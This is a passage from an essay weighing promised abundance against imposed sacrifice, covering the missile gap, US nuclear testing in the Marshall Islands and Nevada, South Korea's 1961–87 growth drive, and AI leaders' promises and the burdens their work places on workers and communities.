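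The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) shows how official estimates of Soviet ICBMs fell. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies said that the Soviet Union could have 500 ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, with new evidence, they lowered the number to 10 to 25, which they later decided was still somewhat high. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war planning, remembered the true figure as four, against about forty American missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

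American intelligence could not watch most of Soviet territory, so analysts decided that finding no missile bases did not mean there were none. This was reasonable, but it meant that a failed search could hardly lower their estimate of Soviet missiles. Chinese officials who took an empty granary as a sign of hidden grain made a cruder version of the same mistake. The agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them. Critics of the government then compared the number of missiles the Soviets could conceivably build with the number the Americans planned to build. In fact, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first model and wait for a better one.

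Several people had reasons to prefer a high estimate of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a missile buildup, consistently gave higher estimates than the other services, and when the Army dissented, it often gave lower ones. In the September 1961 estimate (U.S. State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961), the head of Air Force intelligence still claimed that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. John F. Kennedy, running for president in 1960, told voters that the Soviet Union would be ahead in the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and privately told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Some of the evidence for the race argument therefore came from false claims by the rival himself.

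The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That seems fair for 1957, when Sputnik had just shown that the Soviets could surprise everyone. The analysts also cut their figures sharply once they had better evidence, which Stalin and Mao did not do with their targets. But the buildup continued. Kennedy's government deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Belfield and Ruhl argue that the sprint hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Miller and Arbatov, in *Mad Momentum Redux?*, recall that by 1967 Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, was speaking of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. He said that if a weapon worked, people in many places would press the government to buy it.

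### Bikini

In February 1946 Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, flew to Bikini Atoll and spoke to the islanders after church one Sunday. He compared them to the Children of Israel, whom God had led to the Promised Land. He told them that American scientists were learning to use the bomb "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars", and needed the atoll for tests. The 167 islanders agreed to leave. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Crossroads* says they voted to leave temporarily and were assured that they could return. But *The Displaced Bikinians*, a chapter on their removal, says they were almost certainly influenced by having just watched American forces drive Japan out of the islands, which makes it hard to call their agreement consent. Wyatt had also asked the Navy what compensation he could offer, and learned that he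 could promise only a chance to submit claims.

The Navy took the Bikini islanders to Rongerik, where food and water ran short. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) describes what happened next. The islanders stayed on Kwajalein and then settled on Kili, 400 miles south of Bikini, which was also unsatisfactory. Officials moved some of them home around 1970 but had seriously underestimated how much contaminated coconut they would eat, and evacuated them again in 1978. Lawsuits in the 1980s produced a $75 million settlement and a $110 million trust fund for cleanup and resettlement. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency advised against permanent resettlement under the conditions there. Both sides had expected the exile to be short, but it has lasted eighty years.

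About 42,000 Americans took part in the 1946 tests, and only 15 per cent received badges to measure radiation. The second bomb, which exploded underwater, drenched the target ships in radioactive spray. Stafford Warren, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, repeatedly urged Admiral William Blandy to stop sending men aboard to clean them. Blandy's officers found it hard to believe that a spotless deck could be dangerous. Blandy did not call off the work until 10 August, more than two weeks after the explosion.

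### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test's planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would take little part in the reaction. Within hours, radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls to the east, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

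The tests also harmed people on atolls that the Navy did not evacuate. Makhijani (2025) reports in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* that the average thyroid dose was 270 milligray even on atolls officially classed as having "low exposure". The people of Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl reactor, received an average of 170 milligray before their evacuation in 1986. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2004 that the tests would cause about 500 extra cancers among the Marshallese, and lowered this to about 170 in 2010 after recalculating the doses. Even the lower figure is large for a country that had fewer than 15,000 people in the 1950s.

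### Miners and downwinders

Uranium for the bombs came partly from mines on the Colorado Plateau, where many of the miners were Navajo. Radon, a radioactive gas given off by the rock, collected in badly ventilated tunnels. The US Public Health Service began studying the miners in 1950, but its doctors did not tell them about the danger, because they needed the mine owners' permission to examine them. A presidential advisory committee later found that 410 of about 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer by 1990, when about 75 such deaths would have been expected. Ventilation was a known and fairly cheap remedy that would have prevented most of the excess deaths, so the country's need for uranium does not explain why the miners went unprotected.

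From 1951 to 1962 the government exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada. Wind carried the fallout over farms, where cows ate it with the grass. Radioactive iodine passed into their milk and collected in the thyroids of children who drank it. The Atomic Energy Commission warned Kodak when fallout was likely, because fallout was spoiling photographic film, but did not warn the people who drank the milk. The Commission's booklets told people living near the test site that the danger was slight.

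National Cancer Institute scientists estimate that Nevada fallout caused about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because doses depended on where people lived and how much milk they drank decades earlier. Most people survive thyroid cancer, so deaths would be far fewer. Fallout also causes other cancers. IEER, the research institute that Makhijani heads, estimates 11,000 American cancer deaths from fallout radiation that reached people from outside the body. It attributes most of them to tests outside Nevada, including British and Soviet ones. Simon, Bouville and Land, in *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks*, expect the health effects to continue.

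Congress did not pass a general compensation law for miners and downwinders until 1990. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act gave fixed sums to people with certain diseases if they had worked in the uranium industry, taken part in tests or lived in listed downwind counties. It paid out about $2.6 billion before it lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the payment for downwinders from $50,000 to $100,000, the same as for uranium workers. The renewed law covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. It also covers uranium workers employed as late as 1990, and communities near weapons waste in Missouri, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alaska. Claimants must file by the end of 2027. Separate agreements cover the Marshallese, and a tribunal set up for them has awarded more than $2 billion, most of it still unpaid.

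### What arrived

Some of the promised energy did arrive. Nuclear plants supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, down from a peak of about 17 per cent in the 1990s, but customers are still billed for how much they use. The plants are expensive to build, as the utilities had warned in 1954.

Reactors have also been very safe. Our World in Data, a statistics site run from Oxford, counts about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, mostly from air pollution, and 0.03 from nuclear power, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Some researchers think Chernobyl will eventually kill as many as 60,000 people, far more than this figure assumes. Even then, the rate would be under one death per terawatt-hour, because the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours. The United States probably lost lives by building coal plants instead of reactors,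 though those deaths are easier to overlook than the victims of fallout.

The bomb program trained engineers for nuclear power, and America's first full-scale commercial nuclear plant, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a type of reactor developed for Navy ships. But generating electricity required hardly anything that engineers learned from exploding bombs at Bikini or in Nevada. The islanders and the people downwind were harmed in developing weapons, so the case for their sacrifice has to rest on what the weapons achieved.

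The best defense is that the weapons kept the peace. Wyatt had spoken of ending all world wars, and there has not been one since. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period the "long peace" and attributed it partly to nuclear weapons, because leaders on both sides knew that a war could destroy their own countries. The political scientist John Mueller replied that the memory of two world wars would have been enough to deter them. Nobody can test what would have happened without the bomb, but Gaddis's argument seems more persuasive for crises such as Berlin and Cuba, in which the leaders were visibly frightened of nuclear war.

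But the benefit has lasted only because deterrence has not failed, and it came close to failing in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy thought the chance of war had been between one in three and even. If he was roughly right, peace depended a good deal on luck. Deterrence also required far fewer weapons than the United States and the Soviet Union built, and it did not require hiding the dangers of radiation from uranium miners or from parents whose children drank milk contaminated by fallout.

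### The 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already paused their tests once, in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within two weeks. That October the Soviets exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

Negotiations for a permanent test ban had stalled over how to detect cheating. With the instruments of the time, scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet soil. Their last offer called for at least seven inspections a year, but Khrushchev would allow three. Meanwhile, fallout had become a political problem as parents learned that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from the tests.

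The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under the sea from outside the other's territory, so a ban on those needed no inspectors and very little trust. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, told senators that the treaty would endanger the country's security, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

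The arms race continued after the treaty. The United States alone carried out roughly 700 more tests, all underground, and the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for years. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped their open-air tests, and new fallout dropped steeply. The Americans and Soviets had agreed to the treaty ten months after nearly going to war over Cuba, while each still believed that falling behind the other could be fatal.

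## South Korea's growth drive, 1961–87

When General Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961, the average South Korean earned less than 100 dollars a year, and a newborn could expect to live about 55 years. By 1987 income per person had passed 3,000 dollars and life expectancy was about 70. After inflation, income per person had grown five- or sixfold, and consumption per person had roughly tripled. Most of the promised abundance arrived, and soon enough for most of the people who had worked for it to enjoy it. For example, a seamstress who was 20 in 1970 was 37 in 1987.

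### A thousand dollars a head

The officers who took power pledged to help people who were starving and to build an economy strong enough to stand up to the communist North. In January 1973, Park set a target of 10 billion dollars of exports a year by the early 1980s (Kim, Lee and Shin, *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, 2021). His government's slogan paired this with an income of 1,000 dollars a head. The country reached both in 1977. Inflation helped, since American prices rose by about a third between 1973 and 1977, but exports still more than doubled in real terms.

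Park also asked people to work for their descendants. In a 1967 address, he hoped that when later generations asked what the present generation had done for them, it could answer that it had worked and worked again. Herzen had objected to this kind of appeal. He wanted goals near enough for the people doing the work to reach, and the export and income targets were close to that.

The government hurried because of the threat from North Korea. Before the division, the North had produced about 90 per cent of Korea's metal goods, and it probably had higher output per person than the South until the early 1970s. In January 1968 North Korean commandos came close to the presidential residence in an attempt to kill Park. In 1969 President Nixon told Asian allies to rely less on American troops, and two years later the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea. Hyung-A Kim (2011)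 describes national security as Park's top development priority and the heavy-industry plan of 1973 as his main way of pursuing it.

The threat from North Korea was much more real than the missile gap, but Park also used it to keep himself in power. In December 1971 he cited it when he declared a state of emergency. Ten months later he cited peace talks with the North as a reason to suspend the constitution, and a new constitution let him rule indefinitely.

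### Fourteen hours a day

Jeon Tae-il started work in the garment shops of Seoul's Peace Market as a teenager, earning 50 won and a cup of tea for a fourteen-hour day. Many workers there had tuberculosis because the rooms had little or no ventilation, and some employers made them take stimulants to stay awake. In 1968 Jeon learned about the Labor Standards Act, a 1953 law that set an eight-hour day but that nobody enforced. He bought a guidebook to the law, founded a workers' group and surveyed conditions in the market, and his employer fired him. Labor officials told him and his colleagues that complaining was unpatriotic.

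In a letter to Park, which seems never to have reached him, Jeon asked for less than the law required. He wanted a working day of ten to twelve hours, every Sunday off instead of two days a month, proper medical examinations, and a raise of at least half for the young assistants. On 13 November 1970 police and guards began to break up a protest of about 500 workers, and Jeon set himself on fire. He died that night, aged 22. The labor authorities then ordered the markets to give their 27,000 tailors Sundays off, higher wages, overtime pay and an eight-hour day. His colleagues founded a union, which the government dissolved in 1981.

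Long hours were normal well beyond the Peace Market. Manufacturing workers still averaged about 54 hours a week in the mid-1980s, among the longest in the world. Country Studies, a reference series published by the US Library of Congress, lists workers' main complaints in that decade as low wages, long hours and frequent accidents. It puts the average wage in 1986 at $381 a month, with manual workers earning much less.

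Recorded deaths at work rose from 33 in 1964 to 639 in 1970 and 1,006 in 1975. Much of this rise probably came from counting more workers. The 1970 rate was 82 deaths per 100,000 workers, which implies that the count covered only about 780,000 of the nearly ten million people with jobs. By 1975 the count covered about 1.8 million and the rate was 55. A later comparison put the average rate for established market economies at five. Deaths in small workshops like those of the Peace Market probably went unrecorded.

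Workers had few ways to object. The military government dissolved the existing unions in 1961 and replaced them with a single federation under its control. From the end of 1971, workers needed official permission to bargain collectively or strike. Park's intelligence agency jailed and tortured opponents. In 1975 the state hanged eight men falsely charged with plotting a communist revolution, less than a day after their final appeal failed. A court cleared them in 2007.

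### Foreign orders as a test

Park's first economic policies went badly. His government tried to make cars and color television sets but soon dropped both projects. Within nine months, it lost almost half the country's foreign currency. According to K-Developedia, an online archive on South Korea's development, the government first promoted exports because it was running out of dollars.

A company with an export order received a letter of credit, a promise by the buyer's bank to pay for the goods. The company took the letter to a Korean bank, which automatically lent it money at a very low rate to fill the order. Between 1966 and 1972 this rate was as much as 17 percentage points below the ordinary one, so a company that borrowed 100 million won for six months could save up to 8.5 million won in interest. It could also import its materials without paying tariffs.

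Officials set each year's national export target by adding up the companies' own forecasts. From 1965, Park chaired a monthly meeting where ministers, bankers and exporters compared results with the target. The National's *Hands-on approach that quickly took Korea from poverty to prosperity* describes the room falling silent when Park asked, "Why didn't it meet the target?"

Soviet managers and Chinese commune leaders faced similar questions, and many of the commune leaders answered by inventing harvests. Korean exporters would have found it much harder to invent sales, because their figures depended on foreign customers agreeing to pay. Park therefore had a monthly measure of progress that his subordinates largely did not control.

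The test showed whether foreigners would buy at a given price, but not whether that price covered the cost. A firm that saved 8.5 million won on a loan of 100 million could sell at a loss and still make a profit overall. Some firms did this to meet their targets, and recovered the money by charging high prices at home.

The economist Alice Amsden argued that the subsidies worked because the state demanded results and withdrew support from companies that failed to deliver. Yulsan, an export group that had expanded too fast, collapsed in 1979 when the banks stopped lending to it. But the government could also cut off credit for political reasons. In 1985 government-controlled banks stopped lending to Kukje, one of the ten largest conglomerates, whose chairman had given little to foundations linked to Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan. The Constitutional Court later ruled that the government had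 acted unlawfully.

Exports rose from 5 per cent of national output in 1963 to 28 per cent in 1973, but cheap loans may not have been the main cause. K-Developedia reports that individual exporters had received about as much in subsidies in the 1950s, when exports stagnated. It quotes the economists Leroy Jones and Il SaKong, who thought the most important change was that the government closed off easier ways to get rich. Before the currency reform of 1964, a businessman with the right connections could double his money in a few months through privileged access to foreign exchange, so he had little reason to learn how to make goods for export.

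Consumption rose during the drive, as it should under Ramsey's rule. Real factory wages fell in the early 1960s, then more than doubled by 1979, and farmers kept their land. Foreign money made this easier. The Soviet Union had exported grain to pay for machines, but South Korea had American aid, foreign loans and, from 1965, settlement money from Japan, its former colonial ruler. It also earned dollars by sending troops to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, where about 5,000 South Korean soldiers died.

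### Steel, ships and chemicals

In 1973 the government turned from helping all exporters to building six industries: steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Officials wanted these industries to supply a future arms industry and to provide half of all exports by 1980. Subsidized loans, with interest rates about five percentage points lower than those on ordinary loans, grew to half of all domestic credit.

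Foreign experts doubted that this could work. In 1969 the World Bank helped to block an early steel project, concluding that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The government built a steelworks at Pohang anyway, with Japanese money, and it became one of the most efficient in the world.

The most careful favorable study is Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), which compares the industries named in the government's plans with the rest of manufacturing, before and after 1973. The two groups grew in much the same way from 1967 to 1972, so the other industries give a reasonable idea of what would have happened to the targeted ones without the plan. The timing also helps, because Nixon's change of policy prompted the drive and Park's death in 1979 ended it, and neither event had much to do with how well Korean steel or shipbuilding was doing.

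Lane found that output in the targeted industries grew 128 per cent more than in the others, and value added per worker grew 17 per cent more. In a coarser version of the data that goes back further, the extra output was about 77 per cent. He also divided each product's share of Korea's exports by its share of the world's exports, where a ratio above 1 counts as a comparative advantage. Targeted products became 10.6 percentage points more likely to have one. The gains continued after the subsidies ended, and heavy industry reached half of manufacturing exports by 1983, three years later than planned.

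Industries that bought from the targeted ones also grew faster, and Lane found no sign that the drive reduced investment elsewhere. But comparing two groups of industries cannot show whether the drive made the whole economy grow faster. Lane says the policy had costs his article does not measure.

Kim and colleagues are more doubtful. They used records of individual factories and accounted for the drive favoring certain regions as well as certain industries. They also found that output and output per worker rose faster where the government had intervened. But total factor productivity, the output a factory gets from its workers, machines and buildings combined, rose faster only in the average targeted factory, not in the targeted group as a whole.

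Subsidies can make every factory in an industry more productive without raising the industry's output, if resources also shift to weaker factories. In an imaginary industry, one factory makes 10 tons from each unit of inputs and another makes 20. With 50 units each, they make 1,500 tons. Subsidies then make both a fifth more productive, but the weaker factory has better connections and ends up with 75 of the 100 units. It makes 900 tons and the stronger one 600, so the total is still 1,500. In the targeted industries and regions, the largest tenth of factories raised their share of value added from 65 to 93 per cent between 1968 and 1978, and the extra resources often went to less productive factories. Kim and colleagues calculate that productivity in those industries and regions would have been 40 per cent higher in 1980 if this misallocation had not worsened.

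They also found that the targeted industries became more important as suppliers to the rest of the economy, a benefit that their main comparison leaves out. This change accounts for about a third of all productivity growth in manufacturing in the 1970s. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* summarizes another study in which subsidized firms were still growing faster than similar unsubsidized ones three decades later. The research suggests that the drive built lasting industries but wasted a great deal of money.

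### The correction of 1979–80

By 1978 prices were rising quickly, and several of the new industries had more capacity than they could use. The government had held the won at 484 to the dollar since 1974 while inflation was high, so Korean goods became steadily more expensive abroad. K-Developedia's *Macroeconomic stabilization* describes how officials at the planning ministry and economists at a state research institute spent more than a year trying to persuade Park to change course. In April 1979 the government announced a program to cut export subsidies, slow heavy industry and free some prices. Other ministries fought it, and Park ordered the export subsidies to continue.

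Exports shrank in 1979 for the first time since the early 1960s. In August police stormed a sit-in by women from a wig factory that had closed, and one of the workers died. The crackdown set off a political crisis, and in October the head of the intelligence agency shot President Park Chung Hee dead. Output fell in 1980, partly because of a bad harvest, and unemployment rose from 3.8 to 5.2 per cent.

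Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took over, carried out most of the program. According to K-Developedia's *Industrial rationalization*, the government merged companies and canceled investments in power generators, diesel engines, copper smelting and other industries. It also cut spending and held down the price it paid farmers for rice. Inflation fell from over 20 per cent in 1981 to under 5 per cent in 1983. The mergers strengthened the conglomerates, which later borrowed and invested too much and helped bring on the 1997 financial crisis.

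The officials who warned Park kept their jobs, unlike Peng Dehuai in China, and anyone could see the fall in exports. This is a large part of why the mistake led to a recession and not a famine. But Park still resisted the evidence, and the dispute ended only with his death. In the violent change of government that followed, Chun's troops killed at least 160 people in May 1980 while putting down an uprising in the city of Gwangju.

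### Was the repression necessary?

Defenders of Park say that South Korea's growth depended on low wages and authoritarian rule. Low wages, they argue, kept exports cheap and left companies with profits to invest, and strikes might have frightened off lenders and foreign buyers. An elected government might also have had to share out cheap loans among its supporters instead of keeping them for exporters. Lane gives this last point some support, noting that military strategy, rather than lobbying, determined which industries the government chose.

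The turn to exports began before the dictatorship. The economists Collins and Park date its start to May 1960, when a short-lived elected government was about to take office. Exports grew by 66 per cent in 1960, though from a tiny base. Japan, whose plans the Korean government copied, grew even faster in the 1960s with free elections and legal unions. But Japan was already richer and better educated, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

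Taiwan grew about as fast as South Korea with smaller companies, lower inflation and a more modest push into heavy industry, which suggests that South Korea didn't need giant conglomerates. But Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987 and banned strikes, so its growth doesn't show that a poor country could have done the same with free unions.

The best evidence on whether growth required restricting unions comes from South Korea after 1987. Mass protests that June forced the government to accept direct presidential elections, and thousands of strikes followed over the summer. The Korea Labor & Society Institute's *Korea Labor Policy Agenda 2020* (2020) credits unions with higher wages and shorter hours since then. The economy still grew by more than 8 per cent a year on average from 1988 to 1996. A defender of the restrictions can reply that the country already had factories and customers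 by 1988, so its economy could withstand free unions then but not in 1965. That may be true, but it doesn't justify keeping the restrictions until 1987, and nobody in the government had said when they would end.

If enforcing the labor law and allowing unions had slowed growth by a full percentage point a year, South Koreans would have reached their 1987 income around 1991. At 7 per cent a year, income per person grows 5.8-fold in 26 years, and at 6 per cent the same increase takes about 30 years. A four-year delay might have been dangerous if the North had been about to attack, but American troops were still in the country and the South's economy had overtaken the North's by the mid-1970s.

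The sacrifices also differed in how much they contributed to growth. Long hours increased output, at least up to a point. But better ventilation in the Peace Market would have cost very little, and hanging eight innocent men did not increase exports. South Korea's becoming rich does not show that every sacrifice helped. North Korea demanded more of its people and stayed poor, and many countries whose military rulers banned unions and promised development also stayed poor.

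South Korea had other advantages too. It had distributed land to its farmers before Park took power, most of its children attended primary school, and the United States opened its market to Korean goods. *Directed Development with Large Firms*, a study of the Park years, reports that births per woman fell from around six in 1960 to 2.7 in 1980, which left each worker with fewer children to support. The growth drive may have been the main cause of the boom, but one country's history is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

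Some attitudes from the growth drive have outlasted the poverty that seemed to justify them. Allwork.Space's *South Korea launches sweeping worker safety reforms to address workplaces of death* (2025) quotes the labor minister, Kim Young-hoon, a former train driver and union activist, criticizing the belief that "we should sacrifice some casualties" for faster growth. He said no safety policy would work until that belief changed. In 2023 South Korea had 3.9 deaths at work per 100,000 workers, compared with an average of 2.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

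## What AI company leaders promise and what they ask others to bear

Park Chung-hee promised South Koreans an income of 1,000 dollars per person. The heads of the leading AI companies promise much more, including cures for most diseases and, in one version, a world where money no longer matters. Unlike Stalin, Mao or Park, they don't govern anyone, so they can't seize grain or ban strikes, and they aren't asking the public to eat less. But some of the burdens of their work fall on people who never agreed to bear them.

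### Promises and dates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed promise. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He guessed that biology could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in the five to ten years after its arrival.

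To get this figure, he started from an estimate that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and could have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei infers that biology is short of talent and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and patients take time to respond and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

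If he is right, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, and most mental illness would be curable. He also expects people to live to about 150, partly because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century. As he notes, that gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, so it is weak evidence that adults can live twice as long. He calls all of this guesswork about what happens if everything goes right. He also writes that he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation".

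In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those and good governance people could in theory have anything else. He reasons that once machines build and run the data centers, the cost of AI will fall toward the cost of the electricity it uses. He also expects robots that can mine, drive and run factories to build more robots. Feldman's model had a similar loop, but it included a planner who decided when to switch to consumer goods, and Altman's does not.

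Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the company that became Google DeepMind, told Wired in June 2025 that if all went well, AI would bring an era of "radical abundance", beginning around 2030. That August he told the Guardian that distributing the gains fairly was more of a political question.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, goes furthest. He told The Economist in July 2026 that money won't matter by 2036 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He argued that people want money to buy goods and services, and that AI and robots will make more of both than anyone can consume. He expects falling prices to be the main economic problem.

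None of these large promises has come due yet. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* still put powerful AI a year or two away if progress continued at the same rate. His medical promises come due five to ten years after that, between about 2032 and 2038. Most people alive today could expect to live that long, so the promise is closer to the Xhosa one than to the distant goals that Herzen complained about.

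The arrival of AGI is a poor measure of progress, and much harder to check than cancer deaths, because people don't agree on what counts as AGI. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman greeted the company's Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era". Altman told the magazine that people can get too hung up on the definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once agreed on a financial definition, a system that can generate $100 billion in profits.

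### How the promises have changed

The promises about leisure have already become more modest. In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that technology has long come with a promise of more leisure, that this never comes true for society at large, and that he doesn't expect AI to change that. He predicted that after superintelligence "we're all going to be much busier" than people had imagined, and secretly happy about it. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead*, took this as a sign that tech executives are changing their story. Altman was at least open about this, whereas the Soviet Party's 1961 Programme promised the shortest working day in the world and the date for it was later quietly dropped.

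He may be right, since people in rich countries have tended to use much of their gains to buy more things instead of working less. But he and Musk describe quite different futures, and a graduate deciding whether to take on student debt can't plan for both.

The leaders also say more about politics than they used to, though Altman had mentioned governance from the start. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, replied to Musk that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In an essay of June 2026, Amodei warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", with most of the gains going to a few. These qualifications are sensible, but they also make the companies responsible only for producing the abundance and leave governments to share it out. If governments fail to do so, the companies can say that they did their part.

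### Staff and investors

Employees of AI companies work very long hours. *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025), an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, describes weeks of 80 hours or more becoming normal at AI startups. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, expects such weeks. Lovable, another coding company, advertised jobs with long hours and "AGI timelines approaching". Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told its AI staff that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". By comparison, South Korean factory workers averaged about 54 hours a week in the mid-1980s.

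The founders' reasoning has the same form as the argument for sacrifice in the historical cases. They believe that AGI is months away and that the first companies to reach it will dominate the industry, so they think a short burst of extreme work will decide the outcome. Orosz doesn't accept this reasoning. He pointed out that nearly three years had passed since ChatGPT's release, and worried that working hours meant to last a few months could last for years.

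Most of these employees chose the hours and can leave. Scott Wu, who runs Cognition, says the company tells applicants what to expect. Some engineers stand to make ten million dollars or more after one to three years, whereas Jeon Tae-il's first daily wage was about the price of a cup of tea. The staff of Windsurf, a startup that Cognition took over, had less choice. Wu acknowledged that they hadn't expected to join his company, but those who didn't want its hours could take a buyout.

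It isn't clear that the long hours help. Orosz says that overworked people call in sick more often, get less done and quit. Cognition's product was among the least-mentioned AI tools in his 2025 survey, and Icon, an advertising startup that wanted people to work seven days a week, seemed to be turning into an ordinary ad agency. Two struggling companies are weak evidence, but nobody has shown that people get more done in 80-hour weeks than in 50-hour weeks over a year or two.

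Investors also chose their risk, and some have little to show for it so far. Magic, another startup, raised $515 million and said its model could read 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, at once. A year later the public still could not use that model. Startup investors know that most startups fail. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in AI companies has taken a similar risk, probably without thinking about it.

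### Young workers

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He expects this to happen while the economy grows quickly, perhaps by 10 to 20 per cent a year.

Economists usually reply that displaced workers find new jobs, as farm laborers did when machines took over the fields. Amodei thinks AI may be different because it is spreading faster and can do so many kinds of mental work. A graduate shut out of junior jobs in law could try finance or consulting, but not if AI took over the junior jobs in all three at once. Amodei also expects AI to replace less able workers first, and fears that they could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

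The effects measured so far are much milder. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total headcount had not noticeably fallen. Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026) reports that Canadian hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

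The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI, such as a weak economy, explains part of the drop. The American and French studies are consistent with a small effect from AI, mainly on people whom companies have not yet hired. These people have no employer to bargain with and no severance pay, and a graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether AI is the reason.

Amodei wants governments to make up some of the loss. In his June 2026 essay, he suggests wage insurance for people forced into lower-paying jobs, tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs, and, if the jobs never come back, a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found the remedies in the January essay more interesting than its warnings. But workers will bear the loss until a government adopts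 such measures.

### The neighbors of data centers

Data centers need land, water and a lot of electricity. A town that hosts one may get construction work and property taxes, and its council usually has to approve the project. People who live next to the site get the noise whether or not they voted for that council. If the extra demand raises electricity prices, households far away on the same grid also pay more, though they couldn't vote for the council.

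Amodei says that AI companies should cover any rise in electricity rates, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. He regards hostility to data centers mostly as an outlet for wider fears about AI and the economy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026), Altman thinks the industry has explained the benefits of AI badly. He also called public skepticism of rapid change probably a good feature of human society. Wider fears may explain some of the opposition, but a family kept awake by cooling fans has a complaint unrelated to the future of work, and explaining the benefits better wouldn't reduce the noise.

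Paying for the damage would cost the companies little compared with what they spend on the buildings. The ventilation that Peace Market employers didn't install would also have cost them relatively little.

### "Some bad things"

Everyone bears some risk of AI accidents and misuse. In October 2026, Politico's Brendan Bordelon asked Altman how he differed from Amodei, and Altman answered that the "world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and for people "having the agency". Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things' in exchange*, summarizes the interview.

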